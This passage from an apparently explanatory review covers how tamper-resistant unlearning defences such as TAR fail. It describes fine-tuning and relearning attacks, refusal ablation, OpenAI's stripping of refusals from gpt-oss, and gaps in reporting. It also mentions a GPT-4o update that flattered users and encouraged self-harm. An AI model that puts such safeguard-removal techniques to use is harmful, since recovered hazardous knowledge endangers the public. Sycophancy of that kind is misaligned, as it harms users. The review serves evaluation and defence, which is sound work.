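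The list of simulated attacks matters because outsiders may otherwise repeat one of them and think it is new. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that train first on retain-set text and then on biology, so the designers added this type of attack to the training. Average accuracy after two longer attacks of this type then fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. An outsider who didn't know that TAR had been trained against such attacks would take the 29.7 percent as a sign of general robustness.

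Raw results also help with simpler problems, such as inconsistent figures. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues give the average attack success rate after fine-tuning as 61.7 percent in their text and 63.9 percent in the table beside it. One figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, and a reader with the score for each attack could work out which.

Publishing the code does not weaken a sound claim, which already follows Kerckhoffs' principle.

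### Rebuilding a defence from its paper

Without the weights or the code, an outsider has to rebuild the defence from its description. If the rebuilt version fails, the method may be weak, the paper may have left something out, or the outsider may have made a mistake.

Tamirisa and colleagues faced this problem when they compared TAR with two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON. MLAC was designed for an older type of language model, and SOPHON for small image classifiers and image generators. Both needed substantial changes to work on a large language model, so the published results are for "adapted versions". A poor score for either may result from the adaptation. The same caution applies to TAR-V, the second team's implementation of TAR that Hossain and colleagues tested.

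A paper's description of its method may also omit details that determine whether a rebuild works. According to the instructions in TAR's repository, two settings of the software that splits training across processors are important, and a reader would not guess their values from the idea behind the defence.

A tester who has the weights but not the training code may still lack a fair comparison. Tamirisa and colleagues tested refusal by comparing TAR on Llama 3 8B with two other defences, RepNoise on Llama 2 7B and R2D2 on Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning attacks, the success rates were 63.9, 74.5 and 78.3 percent respectively. The rate for undefended Llama 3 was 72.5 percent, but the comparison includes no undefended Llama 2 or Zephyr, so part of the difference between defences may come from the underlying models. With code that runs on any model, a tester could apply all three defences to the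 same original.

Rebuilding is still useful because it shows whether a method works when other people apply it. A successful rebuild is good evidence for the method. A failed one is much easier to interpret if the designers have also released their weights, because the rebuilder can run the same attack on both models.

### How two teams corrected TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR's training code, attack code, rival methods, models and datasets on 7 August 2024. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports attacks on the first biology model and identifies its weakness with chat templates.

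On 14 October, 68 days after the release, TAR's designers announced that they had found contamination in the retain set. They published a second model and asked people to use it for evaluations. According to Qi and colleagues, the designers did this independently, after the tests of the first model were complete. So the designers would probably have corrected this fault without outside help. But outsiders showed that the second model, which no longer had the template weakness, often wrote nonsense about harmless biology.

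With the seed problem, outsiders first noticed that results varied between runs, and the designers then traced the cause to their software. Both teams could work quickly because the weights and code were public.

The designers then revised their paper:

| WMDP biology, Llama 3 8B | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attacks in the average | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
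| Average accuracy after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average accuracy after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |

TAR's average got worse even though the attacks were shorter, which is consistent with the first tests having been too easy. Its lead over RMU grew slightly, from 26 points to 30, so the revision narrowed the claim but left TAR ahead. The table can't show how much each change contributed, because the designers changed the model, the list of attacks and the handling of seeds at the same time.

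The correction didn't reach every copy. In August 2026, the commercial host Featherless still offered the first model, as *Llama 3 8B Instruct TAR Bio* (2024), and described it as suitable for general-purpose conversation, although Qi and colleagues had found that it could hardly do any grade-school maths.

### The case against release

Out-of-date copies of a model are a nuisance in research, but they could do serious harm if the model is dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.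 A developer can't delete other people's copies of a model or see how they use them, and users can switch off any filters that came with it.

If an unlearned model still contains the hazardous knowledge, releasing its weights publishes that knowledge, and the only protection left is the time and money needed to recover it. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance that second-party testers have confirmed lasts for several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to carry out the attack, because that person can upload the recovered model for everyone else. People already share thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

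Attackers can also wait for better attacks to use on the released weights, which never change. A paper that breaks the defence may include working instructions for doing so. Attack settings that reliably got past TAR were public four months after its first release.

The strongest objection is that a developer who releases a model to test its defence learns of any failure at the same time as attackers do, and can't repair the released copies. The re-tests described so far give little reason to expect that the defence will hold. The problem also arises outside language models. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that modest further training brought back abilities that developers had tried to keep out of an open biology model by filtering its data.

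### Public originals and new models

This argument is much weaker when the original model is already public. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already released. Anyone who wants that model's knowledge of biology can download the original instead of attacking the TAR version. The same is true of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. So for most academic work on unlearning, danger is a poor reason to withhold the weights.

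Release still carries some risk. A forget set gathers hazardous text in one place, so designers may have to restrict access to it even when they publish everything else. Unlearning can also weaken other safeguards, and both TAR models answered more harmful requests than the original did. That is bad for good-faith users, but it gives attackers little they can't already get from existing uncensored models.

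The norms conflict for a new model, because a control run uses the original model, which still contains the hazardous knowledge. A developer who released every item in the list would be publishing the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

A developer that withholds the original model can still release the defended one and publish its own control results. Outsiders can then refute the claim, but they can't interpret failed attacks without the original. Because the release can't be undone, outside testing is most valuable beforehand.

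### Testing without a full release

A developer can unlearn a harmless subject as a stand-in, such as the invented authors in TOFU or the Harry Potter novels, and release the resulting model's weights. WMDP is a partial stand-in, since Tamirisa and colleagues assume that a model that loses the knowledge it tests will also lose the hazardous kind. The developer has to start with a model that is already public or has no dangerous knowledge, because a new model that has unlearned only Harry Potter would still know virology.

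As with TOFU in general, results on the stand-in may not carry over to what a model learned in pretraining. The developer can check this privately by running the same attacks on the stand-in and on the real subject. If the recovery curves look very different, outsiders' results on the stand-in are a poor guide to the real subject.

Another option is gated access, in which the developer gives the weights to a few named testers. They can run any attack, including fine-tuning. But any copy can leak, and one leak is as bad as a public release. The developer also chooses the testers and may want a say in what they publish. A paper that relies on gated testing should say who had access, for how long and whether they needed approval to publish.

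A fine-tuning service lets outsiders attack a model without receiving its weights. Testers submit training text, the developer trains a copy of the model on it, and the testers question the result. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who uses such a service as a step towards release has a reason not to filter the training text, since it wants to see what people would do with the model. However, testers can use only the training methods on offer. Testers using a service with a fixed learning-rate schedule and no choice of add-on could have missed the attacks that broke TAR.

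In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, perhaps from prompts to a fine-tuning service and then to the weights. It can withdraw access at any point before it releases the weights. But few successful attacks at an early stage are only weak evidence that the model will resist attacks at the next. Most of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested held up fairly well against prompts but not against attacks on activations or weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a staged release in the developers' reports they surveyed, although a developer could carry one out without reporting it.

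More technical forms of partial access exist, but none is ready for this use. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, such as the three layers that RMU changes. A developer can also release a model in encrypted form and keep sole control over which inputs it will accept. Current methods for this handle tens of millions of weights, but the models in this literature have billions.

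An outside team can instead work inside the developer's company. This suits a new model because the team can run controls on the original without taking a copy. The nearest example in the survey is gpt-oss, though OpenAI attacked that model itself, by fine-tuning it before release, and described the test in a separate paper. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model with a published test of this kind. Even with an outside team, the developer controls the computers and the schedule, and readers can't repeat the work. It would help to agree on the attacker budget and the right to publish any result before the tests begin.

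Prizes could attract more outside testers. According to Casper and colleagues, many developers of open models already take part in flaw bounties, which reward people for reporting faults. However, some large developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A prize for recovering hazardous knowledge would also require giving contestants the model, which carries all the risks of an open release.

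Invented facts would avoid that. An organiser could teach a public model a secret list of fifty invented people, each with a four-digit number, then unlearn the list and publish the weights. The numbers exist nowhere else, so no training text could teach them to the model. A contestant who guessed all fifty would expect

$$50 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.005$$

correct answers, so even two or three right answers would almost certainly have come from the weights. This would remove the need for a never-trained reference, though the facts would again come from a short period of fine-tuning.

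An unclaimed prize would be harder to interpret, because skilled attackers might not have tried to win it. The organiser should therefore publish the number of entrants and the attacks they ran.

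## What papers and developers report today

Each of the five norms has at least one paper that follows it, but a few good examples don't show how common good reporting is. That takes surveys of practice, such as Casper and colleagues' review of safeguards for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outsiders have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

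### How firm the contrast is

The contrast is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the two figures. Casper and colleagues qualify the second figure with "to the best of our knowledge" and give thirteen citations. They don't describe how they searched for studies or how they got a number of steps from each.

The two figures also use different units, examples and steps. RepNoise's designers claimed resistance to 10,000 harmful examples, which is 2,500 steps in batches of 4, 625 in batches of 16, and about 156 in batches of 64. In batches of 16, both figures are several hundred steps, so some of the apparent gap between designers and outsiders could come from the difference in units.

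At least two of the review's thirteen citations show that fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusal training, which wasn't designed to resist tampering. The review cites three studies of methods that were designed to resist it, by Łucki and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Che and colleagues. All three share authors with the review, Peter Henderson on the first two and Casper and Robert Kirk on the third.

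The figure is still an informed estimate for defences published up to 2025, and a paper that quotes it should present it as an estimate. TAR's designers themselves now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and 22 researchers from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute signed the review.

### What developers of popular open models disclose

Casper and colleagues surveyed developers more systematically. On 15 October 2025, they identified the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and picked each one's most downloaded model. They added six image and video models, most of which other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. Then they read the technical reports and recorded which of five kinds of safeguard each mentioned.

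| Safeguard mentioned in the developer's report | Text models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies of the model | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only model with published tampering tests. No developer in the sample mentioned training a model to resist tampering, so none made the kind of robustness claim that unlearning papers make.

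Casper and colleagues warn against reading the table as a scorecard, because they recorded how extensively a report covered a safeguard, from a sentence to a separate paper, and did not judge the safeguard's quality. A developer may also have used a safeguard without reporting it. The sample favours popular models over capable ones, so it leaves out Kimi K2, which OpenAI's researchers treated as a frontier open model in their own comparison. The survey ends in October 2025 and doesn't cover later releases.

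Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, reached a similar conclusion from different documents. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, as does one contributor to the review. They found that Meta reported assessing the risk that its Llama models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a short section showing that the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud or privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues know, neither Meta nor Alibaba tried to remove a model's safeguards before testing it.

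### The tests on gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

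They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

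Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges hardly changed. In simulated computer networks, every model they tried scored zero unless it received hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That estimate suits an attacker who can practise offline much better than one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

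OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is better reported than most unlearning papers in some respects. It states its threat model explicitly and assumes a strong attacker. It also compares the altered model with the original, which shows that much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Outsiders can download gpt-oss and try to get stronger results, although OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

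Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss measured how capable the model could become, rather than whether removed knowledge comes back. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had apparently removed little. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training it on more biology. Giving the model the filtered-out documents would have been the closest counterpart to a relearning attack, and they list this among the things that might have raised its scores further.

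The comparison with other open models has a known bias because Wallace and colleagues altered only gpt-oss and tested the others as released. The published scores therefore probably understate the other models' worst-case risk, which makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues also caution that a series of releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

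### A cheaper test that other developers could run

Few developers would spend millions of dollars on such a test. Dombrowski and colleagues offer a much cheaper one. Their toolkit removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after, using the score

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, from a set of 1,111 about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The safety gap is the rise in the score after the safeguards are removed. In an invented example, a model that answers 70 percent of WMDP questions correctly and complies with 10 percent of requests scores 0.07. If removing the safeguards raises its compliance to 95 percent, it scores about 0.67, a gap of 0.60.

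The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning, for example on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by refusal ablation, which needs no training. Refusal ablation finds the activation pattern associated with refusing and edits the weights so that the model can't produce it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size across Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

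The score suits refusal training better than unlearning. A model that has truly lost the knowledge still gets about 25 percent on WMDP by guessing, so if it complied fully it would score 0.25 despite being of no use to an attacker. WMDP accuracy alone is more informative for unlearned models. The toolkit includes 1,000 harmless fine-tuning examples, and if an unlearned model's WMDP accuracy recovered after training on them, the knowledge must have survived. Łucki and colleagues ran this kind of test, and the toolkit provides ready-made software for repeating it.

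### Five recent unlearning papers

The table below covers five papers from 2025 and 2026 that propose an unlearning method, or an addition to one, and describe a relearning test in enough detail to compare. The sample is hand-picked and probably makes the field look better than it is, because all five papers tested relearning, which was rare in the earlier papers that Lynch and colleagues surveyed.

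| Paper | Text the attacker holds | Attack budgets | Did the attack influence the reported model? | Also attacked for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Up to 400 forget-set samples | Three step counts per dataset | Possibly | Rival methods |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | The whole forget set | One pass | No sign of it | A rival method |
| Sondej and colleagues | Sentences for half of the questions | Ten passes | Yes | The original model and rival methods |
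| *Crossing the Margin Cliff* | 20 examples in the main attack | Seven, from 1 to 100 | Yes, through the choice of settings | The same models without the added training |
| Tang and Khanna | 40 questions and answers | Seven points up to 64 steps | Apparently not | The same methods without the added term |

Three of the five tested more than one budget. Even if the sample were random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the field that does so would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The table shows that each kind of gap exists in recent work, but not how common each one is.

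The "possibly" for Yan and colleagues comes from an appendix. Their method, PRISM, attaches a probe to one of the model's layers, and the appendix compares twelve choices of layer under the relearning attacks used for the main results. The main results use layer 32, which scored 33.0 on questions about the Harry Potter novels after 100 steps, the second-lowest score of the twelve. Three rival methods scored between 33.8 and 35.4. Nine of the other layers scored 37.8 or more, so with any of those layers PRISM would have looked worse than all three rivals.

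PRISM's advantage is better supported on reciting the novels' text, where it beat all three rivals at ten of the twelve layers. Layer 32 also kept the most knowledge of the retained material before any attack, which would be a fair reason to choose it. But the published scores come from one of the layers that did best under this attack.

The same paper shows why a control is useful. In one test, Yan and colleagues tried to draw out hazardous answers over a conversation of several turns, and succeeded on 19.6 percent of requests to the PRISM model and 24.2 percent of requests to the original. Without the second figure, a reader could credit PRISM with more protection than it added. The paper's main relearning table has no row for the original model.

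TOFU comes with a reference model that never saw the forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report its ordinary scores but leave it out of their tables for rephrased questions, trick prompts and the suffix search, where those scores suggest it would have been useful. The reference's answers to forget-set questions had an overlap of about 0.4 with the true answers, because a plausible guess shares many words with the truth. BLADE's overlap was about 0.04, so it wasn't answering like a model that had never seen the material, and Toufikuzzaman's team acknowledge that it sometimes answers in strings that aren't language. A trick prompt counted as a success only if the overlap passed 0.5, which a model that writes no words can't reach even if it retains the knowledge.

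Both papers announce that their code is available, but neither announcement mentions weights. An outsider would first have to rerun the unlearning. For BLADE, this takes only 13 minutes to about two hours on one GPU in the timed cases, but the outsider would then be attacking a new copy, not the model behind the published figures.

### Guidance from institutes and conferences

Casper and colleagues compared their list of safeguards with four earlier overviews for open-weight models and found that three cover testing under tampering, including one that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. But an overview can cover these tests without requiring anyone to state a threat model or attack the original model, and Casper and colleagues note that the field still has no standard procedure for tampering tests.

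Conference rules can change what authors write. Toufikuzzaman's team list the AI tools they used because the Association for Computational Linguistics has a policy on it. Yan and colleagues include a reproducibility statement that covers code, datasets and hardware. This kind of statement helps a reader repeat the experiments, but it doesn't cover whether the attacks were strong or whether the attacks were used in choosing the model, so a reader could repeat the experiments perfectly and get the same overly favourable result. Two more lines could report which attacks influenced the defence and how the original model did under the same attacks.

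### What keeps reporting thin

The most obvious reason for limited reporting is the amount of computing that testing requires, which is a real constraint for large models. Dombrowski and colleagues can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight high-end processors, but not larger ones. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues needed 7,560 attacks for 21 fairly small models. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet knows which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant, so it is hard to shorten a search safely.

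For the models in most unlearning papers, computing time explains much less. Yan and colleagues report that a step of gradient ascent, which takes about as much computing as a step of relearning, takes 4.3 seconds on their four processors. At that speed, the 150 steps in their threat model take 11 minutes, and 1,500 take less than two hours. The longer attack might take seven hours on the single processor they allow the attacker.

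Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report using about 450 processor-hours, not counting failed attempts and searches over settings. They ran the relearning attack once for each of six combinations of model and forget set. Using five seeds at four budgets for each combination would have made 120 runs, each a short pass or a few passes over at most 400 questions and answers. They did make 120 runs to show that BLADE's ordinary scores hardly depend on its settings, which took roughly 100 processor-hours at the average training times they report.

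They attribute the small scale of the relearning test to OpenUnlearning, the toolkit they used for every method, which supports attacks only on TOFU. Many teams probably report what their toolkit measures by default. If so, adding a relearning curve and an attacked reference model to the toolkit would improve reporting more than asking each team to build its own.

Incentives are harder to change. Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have little reason to develop strong safeguards for open models, and they worry that, without common tests, developers will add superficial safeguards that pass whatever evaluation they happen to use. For researchers, the work is risky and the reward limited, since any such safeguard will fail against enough effort. Researchers who propose a method also have a more immediate reason to test it lightly, because a stronger attack can only lower the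 score in their results table, and a competitor who skips that attack will look better to readers comparing the two tables.
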